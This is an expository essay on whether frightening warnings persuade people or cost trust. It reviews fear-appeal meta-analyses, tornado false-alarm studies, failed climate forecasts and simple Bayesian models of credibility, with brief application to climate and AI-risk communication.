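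The formula is cruder than the model. The average discriminating value in any sample is zero, because standardised scores average zero. The formula therefore tends to put about half of any group on each side, even in a town where every home has a filter and nobody feels helpless. It can show who feels more helpless than their neighbours, but not whether anyone has passed the critical point. It can also give a positive value to someone who barely notices the threat, although the model predicts that this person will do nothing.

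Witte tested the formula in two pilot studies, with 40 and 146 students who read a message about preventing AIDS. In both, students with positive values had significantly better attitudes towards condoms than the other students. The groups did not differ significantly in their intentions to use condoms or, in the larger study, in what they reported doing over the next six weeks. Witte describes the statistical support as weak and the results as preliminary. The studies sorted students by what they already believed instead of randomly assigning them different messages, so something else about the students could explain the differences.

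### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses provide more evidence by combining the results of many studies. They usually report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations.

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones. Strong appeals changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could act effectively against the threat, and provoked the most defensive reactions when it did not. The extended parallel process model predicts this pattern, although a fear appeal can persuade some people while making others defensive.

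*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest meta-analysis, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The average effect was *d* = 0.29. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the fear appeal moved further towards its recommendation than about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages with an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those without one.

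Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish the strong claim that fear appeals backfire without efficacy information from the weak claim that they are only less effective without it. Their results support the weak claim, and they report finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. That finding describes averages, and some individual studies did find negative effects.

They also compared high with moderate levels of fear, using the 21 samples that included at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, with an uncertainty range from −0.34 to 0.24. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening therefore seems to achieve little on average, but the range includes both a useful gain and a harmful loss. This is weak evidence against the hope that apocalyptic framing will succeed where ordinary alarm has failed.

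*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) reached a less favourable conclusion, finding that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and just six studies qualified.

### How study selection changes the answer

Both conclusions could come from the same facts. Suppose a clinic tests four leaflets about tetanus, each on 100 people, and counts how many book a vaccination.

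| | No directions to the clinic | Directions to the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Mild leaflet | 20 | 24 |
| Frightening leaflet | 18 | 40 |

A study that compared only the frightening leaflet with directions and the mild leaflet without them would find 20 extra bookings, and would probably enter the literature as evidence that fear works. In the full experiment, fear added 16 bookings when people knew where to go and reduced bookings by two when they didn't. Peters and colleagues wanted experiments to test all four combinations because only then can researchers separate the effect of fear from the effect of the help that comes with it.

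Tannenbaum and colleagues accepted any experiment in which one group received a more frightening message than another, even if the other group received no message. Many of their comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of the frightening message and any advice included with it. These comparisons are useful for a health campaign deciding whether such a message is better than nothing. They are less informative about a speaker who can describe a disaster but has no remedy to offer.

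A message that says nothing about efficacy also does not necessarily leave its audience feeling helpless. An anti-smoking message with no efficacy statement still reaches smokers who know that quitting would help. This may be why messages without efficacy statements had a positive average effect in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data. An experiment that deliberately creates low efficacy may instead tell people that the recommended action is difficult or unreliable, which is closer to the situation in which Witte expects people to control their fear.

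The choice of outcome probably matters too, because it is easier to approve of a behaviour such as exercise than to adopt it. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one figure for each sample, whereas Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour.

The stricter selection is the better test of how helpless audiences respond, but six studies are too few to settle the question, particularly because individual studies disagree so much. The effect sizes that Tannenbaum and colleagues list show some of this disagreement. In a 2009 study of anti-smoking messages by Wong and Cappella, the effect on intentions was −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy, almost exactly as the model predicts. In a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, which urged women to exercise, the effect was 1.42 with no efficacy message and 1.22 with both kinds. A 1966 study by Chu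 fits the model even less well. Moving from moderate to high fear changed behaviour by 1.06 standard deviations in the low-efficacy group, where the model predicts that people will give up, and by only 0.36 in the high-efficacy group.

### Newer evidence on efficacy information

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined which kind of efficacy information makes fear appeals more effective. Across 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when the appeal said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it gave no information on this. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no measurable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without it).

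This conflicts with the usual advice. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (2014), a review of six earlier meta-analyses by Robert Ruiter and colleagues, concluded that raising self-efficacy was especially important. Gaps in the research may partly explain the disagreement, because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one manuscript in which researchers varied the two kinds of information separately. Self-efficacy may also matter a great deal but be hard to change with a sentence of encouragement.

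Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that varied both fear and efficacy information. Among people who received a highly frightening message, those who also received positive efficacy information scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on intentions and behaviour. That is more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals. Some of the gap may exist because the comparison group in some experiments read that the remedy was difficult or ineffective. The figure also doesn't show that frightening people without offering a remedy is worse than leaving them alone.

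The main analysis, which comes closer to answering that question, includes 17 comparisons in which the fear appeal cast doubt on its own remedy, for instance by saying that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. Bigsby and Albarracín treat this result cautiously because there are few such studies, and they suggest that researchers may have written more persuasive messages for the fear condition than for the comparison. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that an inadequate remedy makes a fear appeal backfire.

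The argument over fear appeals continued in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues wrote in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that the reasoning behind them is "only true under specific, rare circumstances", and concluded that the evidence does not support their use. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarised their main argument as being that no convincing experiments show fear appeals working on people without high self-efficacy. Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, replied that recent evidence shows picture warnings on cigarette packs reduce smoking.

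These positions are closer than they sound. Smokers already know the remedy, so fear might help them even if it does nothing for people who see no way to avoid a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* also points out that researchers broadly agree it is useful to tell people how to cope with a threat. The evidence so far supports the weak version of the efficacy claim better than the strong one. A fear appeal without a remedy will usually achieve less and may make some people defensive, but it does not reliably make behaviour worse.

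The model is difficult to test because a short message may hardly change how threatened or capable people feel. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which about 370 people read articles about the disease that varied in threat and efficacy. The more threatening article raised perceived threat only from 16.53 to 16.86, and intentions to follow the recommended measures did not rise. The efficacy information made people slightly more confident that they could follow the measures, but no more confident that the measures worked. Because the groups felt almost equally threatened and capable, the null result is weak evidence against the model.

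### Dangers that only governments can reduce

Most of this research is about personal health. About 80 percent of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis concerned subjects such as smoking, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases, and only 11 of the 158 comparisons were about the environment or society. The effect in those 11 was 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect of 0.24 for the environment and society, but it came from 13 samples and had an uncertainty range of 0.02 to 0.45. The outcomes they measured also included attitudes, so frightening messages on these subjects might change what people think more than what they plan to do.

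There is good reason to expect a difference. A person who wears sunscreen gets most of the benefit whether or not anyone else wears it, but giving up flying makes almost no difference to the climate unless a great many other people, companies and governments also act. Someone can therefore conclude that their own action won't work without being defensive or misinformed. AI campaigners have the same problem when they ask the public to press for government action.

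For such dangers, the important factor may be collective efficacy, a group's shared belief that it can achieve something by acting together. A person can hold this belief strongly while knowing that their own contribution is tiny, as many voters do. Capstick and Pidgeon's finding fits this idea, since people who doubted that any action on climate change would help were especially likely to be unconcerned. But their study did not test whether increasing collective efficacy changes how people respond to a frightening message.

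Feldman and Hart, who ran the experiment on the term "climate emergency", have also divided political efficacy into smaller questions. As Nexus Media News explains, internal efficacy is whether you know enough about politics and climate change to write to your representative, and external efficacy is whether the representative would take any notice. Response efficacy also matters, because the policy has to work if the government adopts it. Someone who gives each of the three a 50 percent chance, and treats them as independent, would conclude that writing the letter has a one in eight chance of helping. Efficacy information that addresses only the policy, such as the news that solar power is cheap, leaves the other two doubts in place.

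Hart and Feldman (2014) reviewed 440 transcripts about climate change from ABC, CBS and NBC, spanning six years ending in 2011, to see whether television news gave Americans this kind of information. According to the University of Michigan's *Network news climate change stories rarely report both impact, action*, the networks covered both the effects of climate change and actions against it, but rarely in the same broadcast. Hart warned that people who hear about the threat without solutions may ignore the message and become less likely to take political action.

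The study examined what the networks broadcast but did not observe viewers, so Hart's warning about them is a prediction. A regular viewer might see a report on melting ice on Monday and one on wind farms on Thursday, and connect them. Mentioning an action also does not always raise efficacy. A report that politicians have blocked a climate bill is about action but could easily make viewers feel more helpless. The coverage is also at least 15 years old. Still, the study shows that a well-informed viewer could have heard a lot about the danger without often hearing, at the same time, what anyone could do about it.

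In a dissertation applying Witte's model to climate change, Scharks looked for threats and efficacy messages in *The New York Times*, *The Times* of London and *The Economist*, and found that about half of the advertisements mentioned a threat.

Witte's examples suggest that people want efficacy information about what institutions will do, not only about what they can do themselves. After Chernobyl in 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte quotes a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened. Individuals would have controlled hardly any of those measures.

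But the model fits political dangers badly in its treatment of protest. Witte writes that people who live next to a nuclear reactor may control their fear by denying the risk, ignoring it or engaging in "angry protests". She also quotes a grassroots activist who said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry", as an example of an emotional reaction to a threat. If only a government can close the reactor, protest may be the neighbours' most practical way to control the danger. A researcher who counted every angry reaction as fear control would record a successful campaign as a failure.

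The effect of anger on trust also depends on whom people are angry with. When a company or public agency runs a hazardous site and also issues the warnings, anger at the source of the danger is hard to tell apart from anger at the speaker. The two are easier to separate for climate scientists, who did not build the power stations they warn about. A speech that makes people furious with oil companies could leave their trust in scientists intact, or even increase it, while anger at the scientists themselves would reduce it. Researchers studying fear appeals on political subjects would need to ask about the two kinds of anger separately.

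### How little the research says about trust

None of these meta-analyses measured how fear appeals affect trust in the speaker. Tannenbaum and colleagues included studies that measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour concerning the risk or the recommended solution. Bigsby and Albarracín required a measure of intentions or behaviour, and Peters and colleagues required a measure of behaviour. A study that measured only the speaker's reputation would not have qualified for any of them. Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals do not backfire therefore does not show whether people trust the speaker less afterwards.

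In a 2012 study by Umeh, a fear appeal had an effect of 0.25 when it came from a highly credible source and 0.06 when it came from one with low credibility. With 134 people in each comparison, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, a speaker who loses credibility through one frightening message would find it harder to persuade people with the next. However, the study did not test whether frightening messages reduce a speaker's credibility.

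Witte's pilot studies come closer to measuring perceived alarmism. In the larger one, students rated whether the AIDS message was "distorted", "overblown", "exaggerated", "boring" or "overstated". Students who felt threatened and helpless agreed slightly less than students with positive discriminating values, scoring 2.14 on average compared with 2.39, although the model predicts that they would agree more. The difference was not statistically significant. Witte suggests that people who are already protecting themselves may play down a message because they think they don't need it. If so, an audience's complaint that a warning is exaggerated would not necessarily be a sign of helplessness.

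Students in both studies also rated how manipulated they felt. Those with negative values reported feeling more manipulated, by 3.53 to 2.99 in the smaller study and 2.53 to 2.40 in the larger, but neither difference was statistically significant. The questions were also about the message, not the people who wrote it.

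## Failed predictions and false alarms

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's reactions soon after they saw a message. A prediction can also damage a speaker's reputation years later, when its date passes and the predicted event has not happened.

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 forecasts of climate-caused apocalypse, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of them (61 percent) had expired, meaning that their dates had passed without the predicted apocalypse. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon, reports that the 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the apocalypse 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. It concludes that the apocalypse is always about 20 years out. But at least 37 of the later forecasts must have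 expired by the end of 2020, so more than half of that group had horizons of 20 years or less, and individual horizons varied widely around the average.

The record of 48 failures in 48 attempts is less damning than it sounds, because nobody would have been left to count a forecast that came true in full. As Rode and Fischbeck put it, people can observe apocalyptic forecasts only when they fail. Someone who predicts the end of the world therefore can't build a reputation on occasional successes, as someone who predicts rain every day for a month can.

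Some of the forecasts were also harder to test than the count suggests. According to the Carnegie Mellon summary, the then Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act, and set a new date whenever the old one expired. A point of no return could pass unnoticed, so an uneventful date does not refute a deadline for action. Setting a new deadline does suggest that the old one was wrong, though, since acting after a real point of no return would do little good.

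About 43 percent of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, and non-scientists in less than half of theirs. Forecasts that admitted uncertainty also had fewer search results online, which led Rode and Fischbeck to suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. Fame could explain part of this difference, since a well-known person such as a prince attracts search results whatever he says. The failed predictions that people remember may come mostly from non-scientists, though climate scientists share the blame for them.

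Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failed forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science, and Fischbeck compares this to the boy who cried wolf. But they measured how visible the forecasts were and did not ask any audience whether it trusted the forecasters less. They leave open how much a failed warning should reduce trust and how much it actually does.

### What a quiet period should do to trust

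Suppose a speaker says there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years, and a rival says the chance is 0.1 percent. A listener thinks each of them is equally likely to be right. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, weights each forecaster by the probability they gave to what actually happened:

credence in the speaker = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.47

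The listener's credence should therefore fall from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If the speaker had said 95 percent, the 0.90 in the formula would become 0.05, and the credence would fall to about 5 percent.

| Speaker's stated probability | Credence after a quiet period | Credence after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 99.0% |
| 50% | 33% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 99.9% |

A speaker who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 95 percent instead of 10 percent gains less than one percentage point of credence if it happens and loses over 40 if it doesn't. Speakers who give modest probabilities can still lose credence over time. If the speaker gives a 10 percent chance for each new period and a rival gives 0.1 percent, credence in the speaker falls to 26 percent after ten periods without a catastrophe and 11 percent after twenty.

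With ordinary dangers, rare large gains in credibility offset the many small losses. Before the first period, the listener in this example expects their credence in the speaker to average 50 percent afterward, because a 5 percent chance of a rise to 99 percent offsets a 95 percent chance of a slight fall. With extinction, nobody survives to give the speaker credit, so a speaker who gives exactly the right probability will lose credibility for as long as there is an audience.

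The audience can reasonably lower its opinion after a quiet decade, since such a decade is more likely if the rival is right. But a quiet decade is only weak evidence against a claim of 10 percent. People can easily mistake it for strong evidence, because they may remember the warning of catastrophe and forget the number.

### False alarms in the laboratory

The best-known psychological experiments on whether people respond like this are in Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984). Breznitz told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them watch a clock as the time approached, and then cancelled the shock. He measured their fear by heart rate and skin conductance. After one cancelled threat, a second frightened them less. The drop was larger when the first threat had seemed more probable, as Bayes' rule predicts, and when the new threat resembled the old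 one.

In some of the experiments, volunteers could also protect themselves. Breznitz divided the wait into three successive warnings, which gave them three minutes to act. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began.

Breznitz also tried explaining to volunteers why the threatened shock had not come, but this did not restore the threat's credibility. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), however, advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and its source. Both could be right, because Breznitz controlled the shocks and a volunteer could reasonably conclude that he had never meant to deliver one. A forecaster does not control the weather, so an honest explanation of why a storm changed course gives people less reason for suspicion.

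Being less frightened by a warning is different from trusting it less or ignoring it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, measured trust and action separately. They had 388 students act as the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night the students saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computer, then chose to spend $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing exceeded 20 percent.

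The researchers varied the chance of freezing at which the computer recommended salt. The threshold was 10 percent for one group and 20, 30 or 40 percent for the others. The temperature fell below freezing on 18 nights in every group.

| Computer advised salt at | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
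| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the computer more when it raised fewer false alarms, which is a cry-wolf effect. But the group that trusted the computer most received no warning of 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and the computer's advice hardly influenced their decisions. Raising the warning threshold from 20 to 30 percent, a realistic way to reduce false alarms, had no significant effect on trust, on how closely students followed the advice, or on the quality of their decisions.

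Some students also saw the probability of freezing each night. This improved their decisions, made them more likely to follow the advice, and raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74 across the experiment. LeClerc and Joslyn therefore got better results from stating the uncertainty than from warning less often. However, the students had little at stake and received feedback 60 times in one sitting, whereas someone who hears warnings about the end of civilisation may wait decades for any feedback.

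### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide a more realistic test, because the US National Weather Service issues many of them and most are false alarms. The false-alarm ratio, which is the number of false alarms divided by the total number of warnings, is about 75 percent for American tornado warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) put the ratio for the boy who cried wolf at about 67 percent.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences across the United States in the false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado, to explain casualties from 1986 to 2004. After they adjusted for other factors, including tornado strength and how far in advance the warning came, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries.

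Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes caused more casualties in areas with higher false alarm rates. False alarms may have caused the additional casualties by leading people to ignore warnings, but the study did not observe whether people ignored them. Areas where tornadoes are hard to predict may also be areas where they are harder to survive for other reasons.

Forecasters have since raised the threshold for issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters now miss more tornadoes and give residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite these risks.

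For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of 17 places between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of a tornado or tornado warning, and asked what they had done. In counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that people had taken some protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds that they had taken shelter instead of doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

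Yet these people did not seem to know that they had received so many false alarms. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio was over 50 percent in most areas. Their ratings were unrelated to the true ratio once Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other factors, and did not predict whether they took action. It's hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from taking action if they don't notice them, unless the experience affects them in some way they can't report. The study covered only 17 places, so it had at most 17 false-alarm ratios to compare, and some other difference between places with high and low ratios could instead have produced the result. Only 11 percent of the households the researchers tried to reach took part.

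*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the number of tornado warnings in a participant's county nor the share that were false alarms predicted whether the participant had taken protective action. On average, almost 90 percent of the warnings in a participant's county were false alarms, but participants estimated 39 percent. About 30 percent of participants lived in counties where no warning in five years had been followed by a tornado.

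Imprecision probably does not explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect. By a rough calculation from their figures, a false alarm ratio ten points higher could have reduced the odds of taking action by at most about 6 percent, compared with 18 percent in the earlier study. The two studies therefore disagree. The later one covered many more people and probably many more counties, but only in one region, where almost everyone lives with a high ratio.

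People who *thought* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action. This may be because people who often take shelter have more chances to learn that they didn't need to.

Lim and colleagues also asked how people react after a false alarm. About 58 percent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 44 percent said they would be more critical of them. A person can do both. Another response, chosen by 55 percent, was to look for more information before deciding what to do. Compared with how people felt during a warning, relief rose by 1.63 points and gratitude by 1.38 on a five-point scale, while anger and contempt did not change. These are self-reports, which may be flattering. Relief is also a natural reaction when a storm visibly passes, but there is no equivalent moment when people learn that civilisation will not collapse.

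### Trust in the forecaster

Only one of the tornado studies focused on trust in the organisation that issues the warnings. For *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues surveyed 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions online in September 2012 and compared the responses with official records. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical tornado. Perceptions of accuracy depended partly on the false alarms and missed tornadoes people had experienced, so a forecaster can't protect their reputation simply by issuing fewer warnings.

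Trust could also affect how people remember errors. Someone who already dislikes the Weather Service may remember its false alarms and forget the warnings that saved lives. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were less common, regardless of the actual false alarm ratio.

How people define a false alarm could matter even more. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted, such as "a funnel cloud that never touched down". For 35 percent, it was a warning that nobody should have given. One person said, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about", rejecting both the forecasters' trustworthiness and their expertise.

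The second group's definition is much closer to perceived alarmism. In the fable, the boy was lying, so his neighbours learned about his honesty as well as the frequency of wolves. A forecaster whom people regard as honest may raise many false alarms without losing much trust, which would help explain why a cry-wolf effect is so hard to find. Trainor and colleagues note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, also found little or no effect.

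The effect does seem to occur in some places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State where the evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited for residents who never came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". People learn nothing about the danger from a siren that goes off by mistake, whereas a tornado warning is usually based on a real storm.

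Repeated talk about a danger may also tire people even without a false alarm. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* summarises research by Brenda Mackie in bushfire-prone parts of Australia. Warning fatigue reduced people's attention to warnings and affected their response. Unexpectedly, it was highest at the start of the fire season, before the official warnings had accumulated, and then decreased. The summary connects this to unofficial warnings, such as winter media reports about the season ahead, so official warnings can apparently suffer from fatigue that other sources caused. Climate change is more like this case than like a tornado, since people hear about it for years between the events that would confirm the danger.

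### When a warning is worth the risk

Anyone who might lose trust through a false alarm has to decide how probable a disaster must be before they warn of it. A simple model makes the trade-off clear. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *C* the cost of protection, *L* the loss that protection would avoid, and *K* the future cost of the trust lost in a false alarm. Assume that people protect themselves if they hear the warning. There are four possible costs:

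| | Disaster comes | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | C | C + K |
| Say nothing | L | 0 |

Warning costs C + (1 − *p*)K on average, because people pay for protection either way and the speaker loses trust only if nothing happens. Saying nothing costs *p*L on average. Warning is therefore better when *p*L > C + (1 − *p*)K, which rearranges to:

*p* > (C + K) ÷ (L + K)

If protection costs 1, the avoidable loss is 100 and false alarms do not reduce trust, the speaker should warn when the probability exceeds 1 percent. If each false alarm also does damage to trust equivalent to 10, the threshold rises to 11 ÷ 110, or 10 percent. A speaker who ignored this damage would also warn at probabilities between 1 and 10 percent, where warnings do more harm than good on average.

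*L* includes only the loss that protection would avoid. If nobody can do anything about a disaster, *L* is close to zero however terrible the disaster is, and someone following the formula would not issue a warning. People might still want to know, but the formula does not include the value of knowing.

With extinction, *L* is enormous. If it is a million and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 1 in 91,000. But *K* may not stay at 10. A false alarm about extinction could lead people to ignore a later warning that is true, in which case *K* includes a chance of extinction too. People may therefore have reason to worry about their reputation even when the survival of humanity is at stake.

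Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a later warning will be true and will be humanity's last chance to act. Suppose also that a false alarm now would make people 25 percentage points less likely to act on that warning. If *L* is the loss from extinction, the expected loss from reduced trust is 0.20 × 0.25 × *L*, or 0.05*L*. Since the cost of protection is tiny in comparison, a warning now is worthwhile if its probability of being true is above about 0.05*L* ÷ 1.05*L*, or 4.8 percent. Counting extinction as ten times as bad would not lower this threshold, because ignoring the later warning would also be ten times as bad.

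The result depends heavily on how much a false alarm reduces later action, which the tornado researchers disagree about. If the reduction is 2.5 percentage points instead of 25, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. Nobody has measured the reduction for extinction warnings, so a speaker who says "we must not cry wolf" and one who says "the stakes are too high to keep quiet" may be assuming different values for it.

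The formula also leaves out the trust that a speaker loses by failing to warn. This loss can be large for hurricanes, which lowers the threshold for warning, but it disappears for extinction because no one would be left to lose trust. A large enough *L* can also justify warning about almost anything, including invented dangers. The public can't attend to every warning, so far-fetched ones take attention away from better ones. This lost attention belongs in *K*, even if the speaker never notices it.

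Speakers may also weigh the consequences for themselves rather than for society. A scientist who fears ridicule bears most of *K* but only a tiny share of *L*, which may contribute to scientists' reluctance to discuss worst cases. For a public figure who gains attention from dramatic predictions, *K* may be negative, at least until the predicted date passes. Rode and Fischbeck's finding that forecasts without stated uncertainty are more visible suggests that such rewards exist.

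Speakers can usually state a probability instead of choosing between a flat warning and silence. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 3 percent can say so, and should lose very little trust if nothing happens. Stating the probability makes *K* smaller, so speakers don't have to be nearly certain of a danger before raising it.

### Disasters that warnings prevent

The model assumes that people can tell afterwards whether a warning was a false alarm. But if a warning leads people to prevent the disaster, the result looks the same as if there had never been any danger. Many people call this the prevention paradox, a name epidemiologists also use for a different problem.

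The standard example is the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Some forecasters predicted that power grids and banks would fail. Organisations spent years checking and repairing their systems, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious problems. Ballonoff points out in *Melting Snow* that the forecasts were false as predictions of disaster but may have succeeded as warnings, if people accepted that the problems were real and solved them.

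In the Bayesian example, suppose the speaker had said there was a 95 percent chance of disaster if nobody acted, and that repairs would remove 90 percent of the danger. If the speaker was right, the chance of disaster after the repairs would be only 9.5 percent. After New Year passed without disaster, a listener who knew about the repairs should lower their credence that the speaker was right from 50 percent to about 48 percent. A listener who had heard only "95 percent" would lower it to about 5 percent.

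Speakers can protect themselves by saying in advance what their prediction depends on. If they mention it only afterwards, it sounds like an excuse, and anyone whose prediction has failed can claim that the warning worked. To check this claim, you need to know whether people did something that could have prevented the disaster, and what happened where they didn't.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Y2K warnings were a false alarm. Programmers found and fixed many real date errors, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed.

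Prevention can't explain the failure of most of the expired climate forecasts. Global carbon emissions grew in almost every year that Rode and Fischbeck's collection covers, so the world did not do what the forecasters were asking. The forecasts were wrong about either the danger or how soon it would arrive.

### Confidence before and after an error

Confidence usually helps a speaker until a prediction fails. Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that people evaluating witnesses in imaginary trials initially considered confident witnesses more credible. When a piece of testimony turned out to be wrong, however, witnesses who had been confident about it lost more credibility than those who had been unsure, and the unsure witness could end up more credible. People seemed to be judging calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A witness who is wrong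 about something they were unsure of has at least shown that they know the limits of their memory.

Confident forecasters lose credibility for an error only if their audience finds out about it. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that people gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who turned out to be inaccurate. But when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about an adviser's record when the adviser seemed confident. An apocalyptic forecaster who names a distant date can therefore benefit from confidence for decades, and may retire before anyone can check the forecast.

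A speaker who admits uncertainty doesn't necessarily lose much trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which people read facts and numbers with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, if at all, while a verbal statement that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments used facts about the present, such as unemployment figures, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

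Howe and colleagues (2019) tested predictions of sea-level rise on a representative sample of Americans. Giving the best and worst cases along with the most likely outcome increased people's trust in scientists and their acceptance of the message, but adding only the worst case did not. The benefit vanished when the scientists acknowledged that storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify. This is awkward for anyone warning about an unprecedented danger, who may have to admit that they can't put firm limits on it.

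PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared standard tornado warnings, which show an area on a map, with warnings that gave the probability of a tornado. People who received probabilities understood the likelihood better and trusted the warnings more. Some versions also used colours, which caused several misunderstandings, so the way forecasters present a probability matters too.

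Rode and Fischbeck recommend that scientists regularly make smaller, shorter-term predictions and state the uncertainty each time, so that the public can learn how accurate the scientists are. In the Carnegie Mellon summary, Rode says that people who want others to believe their big predictions must first show that they "can make little predictions". If a speaker gives each of 20 unrelated events a 10 percent chance, about two should happen if the forecasts are well calibrated. An audience can check that within a few years, but no one would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction.

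People who make dated forecasts about AI can take the same approach. But a good record on small predictions is only indirect evidence about large ones. Someone may forecast next year's sea temperatures very well and still have no special insight into whether civilisation will survive the century.

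## The "alarmist" label and what it does to debate

Few listeners have the years it takes to check a forecaster's record. A quicker way to decide how much to trust someone is to judge what kind of person they are. In arguments about climate change, people who think someone warns too much often call them an "alarmist".

Suppose an oceanographer says that the sea at a certain port will probably rise by half a metre by 2080. A critic could reply that the estimate relies on a faulty tide gauge, and the two could then argue about the gauge. If the critic instead calls the oceanographer an alarmist, the argument becomes about the oceanographer, and nobody has to check the gauge. The critic can also give the same reply to whatever the oceanographer says next.

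Bayes' rule shows how much information a listener can lose by thinking a speaker is an alarmist. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, then hears a warning from someone who warns about 90 percent of real dangers and 10 percent of imaginary ones. The listener should raise the estimate to 50 percent. But if the listener thinks the speaker warns 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger is real, the estimate should stay at 10 percent. Later warnings won't change it either, and may even look like further proof that the speaker is an alarmist.

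Discounting the warnings of someone labelled "alarmist" is sensible if that person really does warn about everything. But listeners can accept the label without checking whether it is true. The label can also sound like fair criticism, because it is often reasonable to ask whether an expert deserves to be believed. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes a similar hypothesis, that personal abuse seems less unreasonable when it resembles critical questioning of an authority.

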